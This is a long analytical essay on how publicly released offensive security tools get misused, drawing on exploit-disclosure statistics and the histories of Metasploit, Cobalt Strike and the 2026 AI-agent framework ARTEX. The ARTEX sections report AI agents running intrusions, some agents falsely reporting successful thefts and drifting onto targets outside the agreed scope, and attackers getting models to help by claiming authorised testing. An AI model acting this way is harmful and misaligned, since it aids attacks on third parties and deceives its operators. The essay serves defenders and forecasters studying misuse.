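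Still, the survey counts against the more hopeful claims for the tool. Every administrator on the Internet had been able to get a free list of holes to fix for about 20 months, yet most of the prominent sites still had them. Intruders could get the same list. They did deface the websites of the Department of Justice and the Central Intelligence Agency that summer and autumn, but by Howard's figures an attack on any given machine had been rare up to 1995. Since attacks were rare even though vulnerable machines were common, the main limit on harm was probably the number of people who wanted to attack and had something to gain by it, which a forecast based only on what SATAN could do would have missed.

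### What Metasploit does

SATAN identified security weaknesses, but anyone who wanted to use one still had to find or write an exploit. Metasploit, which the security researcher H. D. Moore first released in 2003, also supplies exploits.

A standalone exploit is often fragile code that works only after someone has adapted it. Metasploit stores exploits as ready-made modules that share one interface, so people can use an exploit without writing it. Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues (2020), in *Improving vulnerability remediation through better exploit prediction*, contrast Metasploit with Exploit DB, a public online archive of exploit code. Using an exploit from the archive usually requires knowing at least how to edit a script or compile a program, while Metasploit's exploits take less skill to use because they run from a user interface.

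This saves days of work for penetration testers and intruders alike. It also lets testers show that a server is vulnerable by taking control of it, which a client can't dismiss as easily as a report that the server might be vulnerable.

### The argument over disclosure

The dispute over these tools is part of an older one about how to disclose newly discovered vulnerabilities. Under limited or coordinated disclosure, the discoverer tells only the software's maker and waits for a patch, while under full disclosure the discoverer tells everyone at once. Publishing a working exploit goes further than either, and adding it to Metasploit goes further still.

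Defenders of full disclosure argue that software makers are slow to fix vulnerabilities until the public knows about them. *Before We Knew It* (Bilge and Dumitras, 2012) cites an earlier finding that 80 percent of the vulnerabilities of 2007 had been discovered more than 30 days before they became public. Makers also give priority to vulnerabilities that are public or about to be. Defenders also argue that secrecy protects nobody if attackers have already found the flaw, and that users who don't know about a problem can't take precautions.

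The case for limited disclosure is that patching takes time. The software's maker has to write the patch, and then thousands of organisations have to install it. Until they do, a public description of the flaw helps attackers find targets, and a public exploit helps attackers who couldn't have written one. In a summary of their research for the LSE Business Review, Sam Ransbotham and Sabyasachi Mitra add that the poorer and less sophisticated parts of society may suffer more of the harm.

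According to Bilge and Dumitras, most participants in the disclosure debate accept that disclosure increases the number of attacks, and supporters of full disclosure rely on this because the threat of attack pushes software makers to patch. The two sides disagree about whether faster patching is worth the extra attacks. Early research did not settle this. One team concluded that disclosure improved security, another could not find equally strong evidence in a smaller dataset, and two game-theoretic analyses reached opposite conclusions.

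A patch shows which part of a program its maker changed, and skilled attackers can work backwards from that change to an exploit. Withholding an exploit after the patch is out therefore does little to stop them. Publication mainly enables attacks by people who lack the skill to do this themselves.

### How often attackers use published exploits

Jacobs and colleagues studied 75,976 vulnerabilities that appeared between 2009 and 2018 on the standard public list maintained by the US non-profit MITRE. For each one, they recorded whether anyone had published an exploit in Exploit DB, Metasploit or several other collections, and whether sensors had detected attackers trying to exploit it against real targets. One of their sources monitored more than 100,000 corporate networks.

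People had published exploits for 9,726 of the vulnerabilities. Attackers had exploited 4,183, and about 2,100 were in both groups. The chance of exploitation follows by division:

- for any vulnerability, 4,183 / 75,976 = 5.5 percent;
- for one with a published exploit, 2,100 / 9,726 = 21.6 percent;
- for one without, 2,083 / 66,250 = 3.1 percent.

A vulnerability with public code was therefore about four times as likely to be exploited as the average vulnerability, and about seven times as likely as one without public code. The same calculation can be applied to two other samples in *Prioritization to Prediction, Volume 7* (2021), a report that the security company Kenna Security commissioned from the Cyentia Institute, a research firm.

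| Vulnerabilities published | Number | Exploited | With public code | Exploited, if code public | Exploited, if not | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1999–2017 (Kenna Security) | 94,077 | 1.8% | 22.4% | 5.4% | 0.8% | 7 |
| 2009–2018 (Jacobs and colleagues) | 75,976 | 5.5% | 12.8% | 21.6% | 3.1% | 7 |
| 2017–2020 (Kenna Security) | 59,695 | 3.7% | 6.5% | 20% | 2.6% | 8 |

The ratio hardly changes, and it matches the figure of seven from Kenna's original 2018 study, as reported in TechBeacon's *Data science takes on exploits*. The samples overlap in time and share some sources, so they are not three independent confirmations. The base rates vary much more, and a low one can simply reflect limited monitoring. Earlier researchers had put the share of exploited vulnerabilities at 1.4 percent, and Jacobs and colleagues got 5.5 percent largely because they had more sensors. Jacobs, Romanosky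 and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization*, combined four sensor networks and found that attackers had tried to exploit 12,243 of 192,035 vulnerabilities, or 6.4 percent, between July 2016 and December 2022.

A vulnerability counts as exploited here if a sensor recorded at least one attempt, successful or not. The base rate therefore gives the same weight to a vulnerability that one intruder tried once as to one that criminals used for years. *Underground Economics for Vulnerability Risk* (Allodi, 2018) cites research in which the top 10 percent of vulnerabilities accounted for 90 percent of the attacks on a million Internet users.

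Metasploit had modules for 1,208 of the vulnerabilities that Jacobs and colleagues studied in 2020. Attackers had exploited 63 percent of these, compared with 18 percent of those in Exploit DB. The modules make exploits easy to use, which could explain the gap, but Jacobs and colleagues write that the data can't show whether the modules cause attacks or Metasploit's contributors are good at picking vulnerabilities that attackers want anyway.

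### Why the ratio is not the effect of publishing

The second explanation applies to all published exploits. Criminals and researchers are attracted for the same reason to a flaw that gives control of a widely used server, and neither group is interested in an obscure flaw in a little-used program.

An invented example shows how much of the ratio this could explain. Suppose there are 20,000 vulnerabilities, 2,000 attractive and 18,000 dull. Attackers exploit 40 percent of the attractive ones and 1 percent of the dull ones, regardless of what researchers publish. Researchers publish exploits for half of the attractive ones and 5 percent of the dull ones.

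There are then 1,900 vulnerabilities with public code, 1,000 attractive and 900 dull. Attackers exploit 409 of them (400 + 9), or 21.5 percent. Of the 18,100 without public code, they exploit 571 (400 + 171), or 3.2 percent. The ratio is again about seven, even though the example assumes that publishing an exploit has no effect.

The real effect is unlikely to be zero, but the example shows that the ratio alone cannot distinguish a large effect from none. It can still give a rough upper limit. If the 9,726 vulnerabilities with public code had been exploited at the same 3.1 percent rate as the others, attackers would have used about 300 of them instead of 2,100. So even if publication caused the entire difference, it would account for about 1,800 of the 4,183 exploited vulnerabilities, or 43 percent. The other 57 percent would have been exploited anyway, including the half of all exploited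 vulnerabilities that had no public exploit.

Two other things probably push the ratio up. First, researchers sometimes publish an exploit because they have seen criminals using the flaw. Bilge and Dumitras found four cases in which the recorded release date of a public exploit was within a day of disclosure, although attackers had had working exploits for at least eight months. Second, sensors miss attacks with private code more easily. Most sensors recognise attacks by signature, a known pattern in the traffic or the file, and security companies can write a signature from a public exploit.

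### Attacks before and after disclosure

A better way to measure the effect is to follow the same vulnerability over time. Bilge and Dumitras did this for zero-day vulnerabilities, which attackers exploit before the public knows about them. They worked at Symantec, an antivirus company, and had records from 11 million Windows computers whose owners had agreed to share data. They took files that Symantec's software had identified as exploiting known vulnerabilities, then searched the computers' download histories for earlier appearances of the same files.

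"Before We Knew It", a 2012 study of data from 11 million computers, reports 18 vulnerabilities that attackers had used before disclosure, 11 of which were not previously known to have been zero-days. The attacks before disclosure lasted 312 days on average, and 15 of the 18 vulnerabilities had reached fewer than 1,000 of the computers. After disclosure, the number of attacks on a vulnerability rose 2 to 100,000 times.

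The upper figure is probably inflated, because Bilge and Dumitras counted downloads of the malicious files before disclosure and detections by antivirus software afterwards. They also looked only at flaws that attackers had already thought worth using, and they missed 24 zero-days that Symantec's own analysts had reported. But no plausible correction would remove an increase of that size. Disclosure spread exploits from a few attackers who had used them sparingly to many who used them indiscriminately. It also gave defenders their first chance to write patches and signatures, after an average of ten months in which they could do neither.

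The study that bears most directly on disclosure policy is Mitra and Ransbotham's *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (2015). It used 2.4 billion alerts from intrusion-detection systems at 960 firms to compare vulnerabilities that received full disclosure with those that received limited disclosure. After full disclosure, the first attack was likely to come sooner, and attacks spread faster and reached more of the firms. The effect was larger when many vulnerabilities came out at once and security staff were stretched.

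The total number of attacks was about the same under both policies, because the attacks that started sooner also ended sooner. Mitra and Ransbotham infer that full disclosure also speeds up countermeasures, so attackers give up earlier. That is plausible, but they observed attackers leaving, not administrators installing patches. If they are right, full disclosure mostly changes when attacks happen and whom they reach, and it would matter much more to a firm that patches slowly than to one that patches at once.

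Kenna Security tested the effect of published exploits on defenders directly, with data on 13 million machines at nearly 500 organisations. When someone published an exploit before the patch, attacks came 98 days earlier on average than when the patch came first. Kenna also checked whether early exploits led to faster fixes or earlier detection of attacks, and found that they did neither. Fixes took 63 days on average when the exploit came first and 53 days when the patch did, and security companies' detection signatures also arrived later when the exploit came first. Among exploited vulnerabilities, those with public exploit code had nearly 15 times as much attack activity as those without, across six times as many organisations.

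The report concludes from this that publishing exploits before patches harms defenders. It claims to have ruled out every other explanation for the 98-day shift, but it did not test whether the two groups of vulnerabilities differ in how attractive they are to attackers or in how they came to light. An exploit may appear before a patch because criminals are already using it, in which case the early attacks explain the early exploit. Kenna also sells software for deciding which vulnerabilities to fix first, though it's not obvious that this would bias the result in either direction. The finding on slow patching is harder to dispute. If early exploits frightened organisations into patching faster, there should be some sign of it among the roughly 500 studied, and there is none.

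Together, the studies give some confidence that publication brings attacks forward and spreads them more widely. How much it increases attacks overall is still unknown. Kenna's factor of 15 and Mitra and Ransbotham's factor of one measure different things, but the gap between them suggests how much the result depends on the comparison a researcher chooses.

### How fast attacks follow

Householder, Chrabaszcz and colleagues (2020), in *Historical Analysis of Exploit Availability Timelines*, measured the publication of exploits, the step before an attack. They followed 75,807 vulnerabilities over six years and found public exploits for 3,164. About 4.1 percent of vulnerabilities had one within a year. That is far below the 12.8 percent in Jacobs and colleagues' sample, probably because Householder and colleagues searched only two collections of exploits, while Jacobs and colleagues searched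 more.

When a public exploit did appear, the median wait was two days and the mean was 91, because most exploits came almost at once and a few came very late. For example, if 90 out of 100 exploits took two days and the other 10 took about two and a half years, the mean would be 91 days. A month without an exploit is therefore somewhat reassuring, but one could still appear.

Attackers are nearly as quick. In Bilge and Dumitras's data on vulnerabilities disclosed between 2008 and 2011, 42 percent of those eventually exploited through malicious files were in use within 30 days of disclosure. But the timing of the first attack is a poor guide to when most attacks occur. Kenna Security looked at the day when security companies first released a signature for each exploited vulnerability. By the end of that day, sensors had detected attacks on 17 percent of the vulnerabilities, but the day accounted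 for less than 0.2 percent of all the attack activity that followed over two years. Misuse often began immediately but took months to reach a large scale.

Attackers can also exploit a vulnerability before it is published. VulnCheck, a security company, plots the time between publication and known exploitation for each year from 2023 to 2026, and it separates out the vulnerabilities that were on its list of exploited ones by the day of publication. For those, publication came too late to help the first attackers. The plots include only vulnerabilities that attackers have used, so they can help update estimates of the lag but not of the base rate of exploitation.

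The data on the share of vulnerabilities exploited, with and without public code, end in 2020, and the data behind the 6.4 percent figure end in 2022. Attackers can now ask an AI model to write or repair an exploit, and a published exploit adds less as the models get better at this. The ratio of seven may therefore be too high for 2026. The base rate may be too low, because people who could never have written an exploit no longer need to wait for someone to publish one.

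### From base rates to forecasts

Vulnerabilities are the only kind of dual-use disclosure common enough for forecasters to check their predictions against thousands of outcomes. For years, organisations decided what to patch using a severity score from 0 to 10, which rates how easily someone could exploit a flaw and how much damage that would do. Severity was a weak guide to which flaws attackers exploited. Of the 4,686 vulnerabilities with the maximum score in Jacobs and colleagues' 2020 sample, attackers had exploited 17 percent. An organisation that patched everything scoring 7 or more would have had to fix 34,530 vulnerabilities, of which attackers had exploited only 9 percent.

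The Exploit Prediction Scoring System, which Jacobs and colleagues described in 2023, uses data on past exploitation to estimate the chance that attackers will use a given vulnerability in the next 30 days. Its model uses 1,477 features, including the vulnerability's age, the maker of the affected software, and whether public exploit code exists. Jacobs and colleagues report that it cuts the effort of patching critical vulnerabilities to one-eighth of what a comparable strategy based on severity requires. Published exploit code can help predict attacks even if it doesn't cause them.

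Forecasters of AI misuse have tests of what a model can do, which are equivalent to the severity score, but they have no dataset comparable to the 12,243 exploited vulnerabilities that the prediction system was trained on.

### The record for SATAN, Metasploit and published exploits

1. What people feared: critics of SATAN expected it to let people with little skill break into systems. Opponents of publishing exploits, including those in Metasploit, feared that it would arm attackers before users could patch.
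2. Whether it happened, and when: reported incidents rose by only 3 percent in the year of SATAN's release, though the count had become less complete. Attackers did use published exploits, trying about 22 percent of the vulnerabilities that had one and 63 percent of those with a Metasploit module. The median public exploit appeared within two days, and many attacks began within a month of disclosure.
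3. Scale: sensors recorded attempts on 12,243 vulnerabilities in six and a half years. Most vulnerabilities, including most of those with public code, never showed up in an attack.
4. What the release added: SATAN probably added little, since intruders had toolkits of their own. Published exploits made attacks earlier and more widespread. They account for at most about 43 percent of exploited vulnerabilities, and possibly for far fewer.
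5. Misuse that the forecasters missed: none stands out. Critics had named the main danger correctly and were wrong mostly about its size. The flaw connected with SATAN was a surprise of another sort, because it put at risk the administrators whom the tool was supposed to help.

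## Cobalt Strike and ARTEX: penetration-testing kits in criminal hands

An exploit gets an intruder onto one machine, and most of the work comes after that. To get a company's files or money, the intruder has to keep the access, find the machines that matter and reach them before someone notices. Penetration testers do the same to show clients what a real intruder could do, and companies sell them kits for it. The best known is Cobalt Strike, whose maker checked its customers, so its history shows how far a seller can keep such a kit from criminals. ARTEX, which a developer published in 2026 for anyone to download, uses AI models to do much of what a Cobalt Strike user does by hand.

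### What Cobalt Strike gives a tester

Raphael Mudge, an American security engineer, released Cobalt Strike in 2012. It began as a paid extension of a graphical interface he had already written for Metasploit. Its main buyers are red teams, testers whom a company hires to act like real intruders for days or weeks to find out whether its staff would notice.

The central part of Cobalt Strike is a small program called Beacon. Once a tester has Beacon running on one of the client's computers, it contacts a server the tester controls, collects instructions, carries them out and sends back the results. Between these check-ins it does almost nothing, and the tester can make its traffic look like ordinary web browsing. The tester uses Beacon to explore the network and move on to other machines. Several testers can share one server, and the product logs their work for the report to the client.

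Cobalt Strike has to be hard to detect, because a red team learns little about a client's defences if the client's antivirus software catches its tool at once. Criminals want it because it is hard to detect, so its maker could not have removed what attracted them without ruining the product for paying customers.

### How a vetted product reached criminals

A Cobalt Strike licence cost several thousand dollars per user per year, and the seller screened buyers. Fortra, the software company that has owned it since 2020, continued the screening. Pirates got around this by removing the licence check from copies of the program and distributing them. In November 2022, Google researchers published detection signatures for 34 cracked releases, ranging from some of the earliest versions to one only a few months old.

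Some criminals paid for genuine Cobalt Strike licences. Leaked chats from the ransomware gang Conti, which the journalist Brian Krebs described in 2022, show the gang budgeting about $60,000 to get one through a legitimate company acting as a front. Vetting probably kept out people with little money and no contacts, at least until cracked copies spread.

By 2016, a gang that robbed banks through their cash machines relied on Cobalt Strike so heavily that investigators named the gang Cobalt. Most criminals started using the tool later. The email-security company Proofpoint reported in 2021 that malicious use rose by 161 percent between 2019 and 2020. Cisco's security research arm, Talos, found Cobalt Strike in 66 percent of the ransomware attacks it handled in one quarter of 2020. That percentage is imprecise because one firm handles few cases in a quarter, but both companies noticed the same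 surge at about the same time.

The tool had been on sale for eight years by then, so its release can't explain the timing. The more likely cause is that ransomware gangs had moved from locking single computers to locking whole company networks, which required moving quietly from machine to machine. The harm from SATAN was also limited by how many people had a use for it, but for Cobalt Strike that number grew.

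### The campaign against unlicensed copies

On 31 March 2023, a federal court in New York granted an order to Microsoft, Fortra and Health-ISAC, a body through which health organisations share information about threats. The order let them seize Internet domains and disconnect servers that criminals were using to run cracked copies of Cobalt Strike. Microsoft said it had linked the ransomware families that used those copies to more than 68 attacks on healthcare organisations in more than 19 countries.

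Police followed in June 2024 with an operation led by Britain's National Crime Agency and coordinated by Europol, the EU's police agency. In one week they flagged 690 server addresses to Internet companies in 27 countries, and the companies had taken down 593 of them by the end of that week. In March 2025 Fortra reported that the number of unauthorised copies it observed had fallen by 80 percent over two years.

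Fortra has a commercial interest in that figure, but a separate series is consistent with it. Mandiant, an incident-response company that Google owns, reports the share of the break-ins it investigates in which it found Beacon in its annual *M-Trends* report.

| Year | Share of Mandiant's investigations with Beacon |
|---|---|
| 2020 | 24% |
| 2021 | 28% |
| 2022 | 15% |
| 2023 | 10% |
| 2024 | 5% |

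More than half of the fall from the 2021 peak came in 2022, before the court order, so the order can't have caused that part. By then, defenders had learned to recognise Beacon, which made it less useful to everyone, including paying customers. The order and the police operation may well explain some of the later decline.

Attackers do not seem to have stopped. Microsoft reported in August 2022 that some were replacing Cobalt Strike with Sliver, a free open-source kit. Others turned to Brute Ratel, a commercial rival whose seller also vetted customers but lost control of copies. The 2025 rise in claimed ransomware attacks came after the whole campaign against cracked copies. Mandiant's series measures only how popular Cobalt Strike is among intruders, so it would look the same if all of them had switched to other tools. The takedowns probably slowed criminals down and cost them money, but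 I know of no sign that they reduced the number of break-ins.

### A survey of 129 tools

Cobalt Strike is a single case, and it is famous because criminals adopted it. In 2020, Paul Litvak, a researcher at the security company Intezer, listed 129 open-source offensive tools and searched malware samples and published attack reports to see which groups had used them. The users ranged from DarkHotel, an espionage group, to the criminals behind the TrickBot malware. Programs for controlling a computer remotely and libraries for hiding code in another program's memory were the most popular. Tools for stealing passwords were much less popular, which Litvak attributed to the criminal market already offering good ones.

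The survey suggests a high base rate of misuse for well-known offensive tools. It can't give a rate for offensive tools in general, because GitHub hosts thousands of obscure ones and a list of 129 probably favours tools people had already heard of. Reports of attacks also cover only the tools that investigators recognised.

Litvak's finding about difficulty is more useful to a forecaster. Attackers rarely adopted tools that took real understanding to operate, even when the tools were powerful. The need for skill protected potential victims, and an AI system that operates the tools for its user weakens that protection.

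### What ARTEX does

A developer using the name Autumn-27 published ARTEX on GitHub in July 2026, according to Cisco Talos' *ARTEX and beyond* (2026). *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* (Greig, 2026) dates the release to August and describes the developer as a Chinese cybersecurity engineer. July has more support, since the FBI and the security company Wiz also give that month.

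The user names a target and an objective in ordinary language. A planner agent (an AI model that acts through software tools) breaks the objective into tasks, and worker agents carry them out with standard security programs. The workers record their findings in a shared graph of machines, weaknesses and progress, which the planner uses to choose the next task. This cycle can run for hours without the user's involvement.

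The user connects ARTEX to an external AI model, which can be a closed model such as Claude or GPT or an open-weight model such as DeepSeek. ARTEX therefore improves whenever a better model comes out, even if its own code doesn't change. It lacks the remote-control component central to Cobalt Strike, and Cisco Talos found operators running it alongside separate programs for that purpose, including the open-source kit AdaptixC2.

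The developer intended ARTEX for authorised testing. It won a red-team competition run by the Chinese technology company Baidu in September, according to IntelFusions' *AI agent tied to China's Storm-0940 hits software vendors* (2026), a summary of research by Wiz.

### From release to attacks

Intruders had been using ARTEX since at least August, according to the FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), a notice dated 13 November. In late September, attackers used it against South Korean financial institutions and took the personal information of about 67,000 people. CrowdStrike, a security company that had found the attackers' servers, published *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026) on 7 October. The developer withdrew the code the next day and denied responsibility for crimes committed with it.

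Later in October, Microsoft said that Storm-0940, a group aligned with the Chinese state, was behind a campaign against customers of ConnectWise, which sells software to IT service providers. *China APT Uses AI Pentest Tool Artex in ConnectWise Attacks* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the group targeted hundreds of organisations and gained privileged access to some of them.

The FBI changed its account of this campaign. Its notice of 13 November said that the compromise "enabled access to more than 2,250 downstream tenants", meaning the separate accounts of ConnectWise's customers. Six days later, JC Post's *FBI warning* (2026) reprinted text saying instead that the compromise led to attempted sign-ins to those tenants. An attempted sign-in may fail, so 2,250 counts targets, and the number of victims is smaller and unknown. The revised wording also fits better with Arghire's "some".

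Sources also conflict on how many organisations Vapor Panda compromised. This Chinese state-backed group used ARTEX against more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries from 17 October, including foreign ministries and defence agencies. Kapko (2026), in *China-backed threat group used agentic AI pentesting tool*, reports that the group compromised about 140 of them in 11 days. Cornelißen (2026), in *ARTEX*, found that CrowdStrike had confirmed activity after a successful break-in at only nine organisations in the same research. The figure of 140 is based on CrowdStrike telling Kapko that about 70 percent of the targets were either confirmed victims or showed evidence supporting "moderate confidence" that they were victims. The success rate therefore lies between 4 and 70 percent, and a forecaster who quotes 140 as a count of proven break-ins is overstating the evidence.

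Other groups have adopted ARTEX. Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) lists Storm-0940, Storm-3358, Onyx Sleet, Pearl Sleet, Crystal Typhoon and Salt Typhoon. In Microsoft's naming scheme, Sleet marks a North Korean group, Typhoon marks a Chinese one, and a Storm number is a provisional label. Cisco Talos adds that the users are mostly financially motivated criminals and groups linked to China.

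On 5 December the FBI published another notice, *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026). It describes ARTEX as one example of a broader shift to largely automated attacks and lists government and law enforcement among the targets. Both FBI notices use "super intelligence" where other sources use "AI". The term refers to the commercial and open-weight models already described and does not indicate how capable they are.

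### What the attackers got for their money

ARTEX's web console was open to the Internet by default, often with the default password, so researchers have been able to watch some operators at work. In Check Point's *Inside ARTEX* (2026), the security company counted 2,557 systems that had hosted the tool, 1,608 of them still publicly reachable. Ten had exposed their whole databases, including the operators' instructions to the agents. Antipov (2026), in *36 миллиардов токенов и три полезных сертификата. Хакеры узнали настоящую цену ИИ*, a Russian report on the study, describes several campaigns from those records:

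- One operator sent agents against ten services that sell certificates for signing iPhone apps. Over two weeks they stole more than 300 certificates, of which three were usable. The AI models cost an estimated $700 to $1,500, or roughly $230 to $500 per usable certificate.
- Another gave the agents 292 targets and told them to steal cryptocurrency. After four days the operator's wallet was still empty, and some of the models had wrongly reported successful thefts.
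- A third attacked 13 sites that trade in hacked game accounts and found more than 190,000 sets of login details. About 3.3 percent of a sample still worked, which implies some 6,000 usable accounts for $180 to $360, or 3 to 6 cents each.

These operators were careless enough to leave their databases open, so more careful ones may have had better results. Even so, the records show how little operators now lose when they fail. A person who spent two weeks getting three certificates might give up, but an operator who spent a few hundred dollars and very little effort can try again somewhere else.

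The clearest change is speed. Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike told Kapko that a human intruder typically issued up to 40 commands an hour, and that with ARTEX the rate could exceed 1,500. This does not mean a proportional increase in break-ins. Wiz found that most of the attempts it investigated against software vendors failed. Its researchers also saw the agent search for a single weak spot for 24 to 30 hours in some sessions.

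It is less clear whether ARTEX makes novices dangerous. The FBI says that people with minimal expertise can use it to run complex operations. Microsoft says groups used it to speed up work they were already doing, and Meyers said only the speed and scale of the attacks were new. These accounts can both be true, because Microsoft mostly lists experienced state groups, while Check Point's databases probably belonged to less skilled people. So far, the experienced groups have carried out the more serious documented break-ins.

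### AI-run attacks without ARTEX

Hackers were already using AI models in attacks before ARTEX. Four hacking groups did so between May and August, according to Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says Four Hacking Groups Used Claude and DeepSeek Models* (2026), a summary of WIRED's reporting. One of them compromised at least 15 organisations in a campaign against Argentine healthcare. In July, OECD's *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI for Autonomous Cyberattacks* (2026) recorded a hacker who had combined DeepSeek with Hermes Agent, a general-purpose framework not designed for hacking.

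There are also direct rivals. *Agentic Attacks in the Wild* (McCarthy and Ramati, 2026) names Cairn, CyberStrikeAI and HexStrike among the frameworks that Wiz has seen in attacks. Cisco Talos found more than 700 reachable installations of another, PentAGI, though some may belong to honest testers.

CrowdStrike counted about 45 attacks by AI agents in September and 126 in October, before the month was over. McCarthy and Ramati reported on 23 November that companies had disclosed another twenty related incidents in about three weeks, and that requests for Wiz's incident-response team had tripled. Security companies sell protection against these attacks and were looking hard for them by then, so part of the increase may come from detecting more of them. But it is hard to explain a near-tripling in one month by detection alone.

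The marginal risk of ARTEX is therefore smaller than the harm people have done with it. Without it, many of these intruders would have used another framework, perhaps a few weeks later. The marginal risk of the whole class of frameworks is much larger, and the pace of adoption suggests that intruders found these frameworks a real improvement on their earlier tools.

### Which models did the attackers use?

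DeepSeek's Flash models dominate in the attacker-controlled copies of ARTEX that researchers have examined. The FBI attributes this to the models' capability, their low cost and the absence of visible safeguards when the user presents the work as penetration testing. DeepSeek publishes the weights of these models, but whether the attacks count as harm from open weights depends on where the models were running.

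An attacker can use a DeepSeek model through the company's own paid service, which would work the same way if the weights had never been published. They can also use it through a reseller, which can host the model without DeepSeek's permission only because the weights are public. Or they can run it on their own hardware, beyond any provider's control.

Most of the evidence points to hosted services. CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) says the group used DeepSeek and another commercial large language model. Greig reports that Amazon found groups stealing keys to AI services and using them to pay for the search for more keys. Only hosted services require such keys. The certificate thief's agents processed 36 billion tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) in about 15 days, an average of around 28,000 a second. Renting hardware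 that could sustain that rate would probably have cost more than $1,500, the top of Check Point's estimate.

Joensen (2026), in *ARTEX, go hack yourself*, tested ARTEX on his own company's domain, running it on the open-weight model GLM-5.3 through the reseller OpenRouter. At least one attacker ran ARTEX on a closed model, OpenAI's GPT-5.4. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) reports that this agent tested its password-stealing program on its own machine and published its operator's secrets. The researchers who caught it found no real victims.

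Evidence of attackers running models themselves is weaker. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* mentions suspected attackers who asked for help setting up models such as DeepSeek locally, which shows that they intended to run them. OECD's *North Korean Hacking Group Uses AI Tools to Automate Cyberattacks* (2026) says that Kimsuky used "local AI tools", but the entry also names GPT-4, which nobody outside OpenAI and its partners can run locally. Neither case involves ARTEX.

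So the ARTEX attacks are better evidence about models with weak safeguards than about open weights. Antipov reports that Check Point saw refusals only from Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, and that the operator who was refused switched to Chinese models. Earlier attackers had sometimes persuaded Claude to help by describing the work as authorised testing. Open weights still matter, because if DeepSeek tightened the safeguards on its own service, resellers could go on offering the versions already published.

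When Kapoor and colleagues rated the marginal risk in this area low, they had seen no successful automation by malicious users. There is now evidence of such automation with open-weight models, but not yet of attacks that depended on the weights being open.

### Did withdrawing ARTEX work?

The developer withdrew the code on 8 October, about three months after releasing it, but copies had already spread widely. The FBI lists copies by other developers, archives, and a commercial version called ARTEX PRO. TechRadar's *AntiFox AI agents hijacked by hackers* reported in November that attackers were using AntiFox, a tool derived from the code, to steal credentials for Amazon's cloud service.

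The number of copies is uncertain. IntelFusions, citing Wiz, says that GitHub users had made more than 12,000 forks (personal copies) of the project by the day it was withdrawn, but a month later McCarthy and Ramati, who work at Wiz, wrote of hundreds. The lower figure looks more plausible, because projects usually have more stars (bookmarks) than forks and the FBI estimates that 1,500 to 2,000 users had starred this one. However, some forks may also have disappeared during that month. Even hundreds of copies are enough to keep the code available.

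The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026) gives the best measure of the withdrawal's effect. Researchers had identified 8,427 exposed ARTEX consoles by their Internet addresses, and 7,596 of them, or 90 percent, first appeared after the withdrawal. One operator can use several addresses, some of the consoles surely belong to defenders studying the tool, and researchers had little reason to look for consoles before October. Even with these limits, the figure can't show that the withdrawal worked, and publicity around the withdrawal may have brought in new users.

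The campaign against Cobalt Strike curbed use of its target more than the withdrawal of ARTEX did. Fortra owned Cobalt Strike, could sue people who copied it, and kept up the campaign for years. ARTEX's developer had given the code away, and ending distribution did nothing to stop people who already had copies from using them. In both cases, intruders could use other tools instead.

The remaining point of control is the AI model that ARTEX needs. As long as operators rely on hosted services, the providers can close their accounts, which no one could do with Cobalt Strike. This control is weak so far, because operators can move to a more permissive service or use somebody else's API key.

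### How the lags compare

Cobalt Strike was known to be a criminal gang's preferred tool about four years after its release, and it was common among criminals after about eight. ARTEX was used in its first known attack around a month after release, and in a campaign against more than 200 organisations after three months.

Several differences between the two could explain the gap. ARTEX was free and had no vetting, and its agents supplied much of the skill that Litvak found attackers lacking. Ransomware gangs and state groups were also already numerous when ARTEX arrived, whereas Cobalt Strike came out before its main criminal users had appeared. Researchers also look for misuse faster now than they did in 2012, which shortens the measured lag even if the real one is unchanged. Careful intruders could easily have used Cobalt Strike unnoticed for a year or two after its release, but use involving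 thousands of servers would have been noticed.

A forecaster who based predictions for ARTEX on how long attackers took to adopt Cobalt Strike would have expected years of warning. The published exploits, many of which attackers used within a month, would have been a better guide.

### The record for Cobalt Strike and ARTEX

| | Cobalt Strike | ARTEX |
|---|---|---|
| What people feared | The seller vetted buyers, presumably because it expected criminals to want the product. | The developer restricted it to authorised testing. The main warnings, of unskilled intruders attacking many targets at once, came after the first attacks. |
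| Whether it happened, and when | Yes. A criminal gang relied on it by 2016, after four years, and use became common around 2020. | Yes. Attacks began by August 2026, about a month after release, and were widespread by October. |
| Scale | Beacon appeared in 28 percent of Mandiant's investigations in 2021 and 5 percent in 2024. | Intruders took the data of about 67,000 South Koreans. One spying campaign broke into between nine and about 140 organisations. |
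| What the release added | A reliable way to move quietly through a network. Substitutes existed by 2022, and attackers switched to them. | Speed and volume, at very low cost. Rival frameworks could do similar work. |
| Misuse that forecasters missed | The main demand came from ransomware attacks on whole networks, which were rare in 2012. | Groups stole access to AI services to pay for further theft. Joensen also found that the agents drifted towards companies outside the agreed target, so an honest tester could attack a stranger. |

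## Published and leaked attack code: Hidden Tear, Mirai and EternalBlue

Hidden Tear, Mirai and EternalBlue had almost no legitimate users at first, whereas Cobalt Strike and ARTEX had both legitimate and criminal ones. Hidden Tear was working ransomware, Mirai was a program for hijacking cameras and routers, and EternalBlue was an exploit that the NSA had kept for its own use. They make a useful comparison group because there were no years of legitimate use to weigh against any harm that followed.

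### Hidden Tear

Utku Sen, a Turkish programmer, published the source code of Hidden Tear in August 2015 with a notice that it was for education only. He suspected that criminals would copy it anyway, so he weakened the encryption. As SecurityWeek's *Encryption Flaw Used to Crack Cryptear Ransomware* explains, anyone who knew when the program had encrypted a file could work out the key and recover the files without paying.

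Sen also hoped to ruin ransomware sellers. According to *Hidden Tear Ransomware Still Wreaking Havoc* (2017), he reasoned that unskilled criminals would attack someone anyway, so it was better for them to use a free program that victims could defeat. This argument about marginal risk works only if most of the people who took his code would otherwise have bought something worse.

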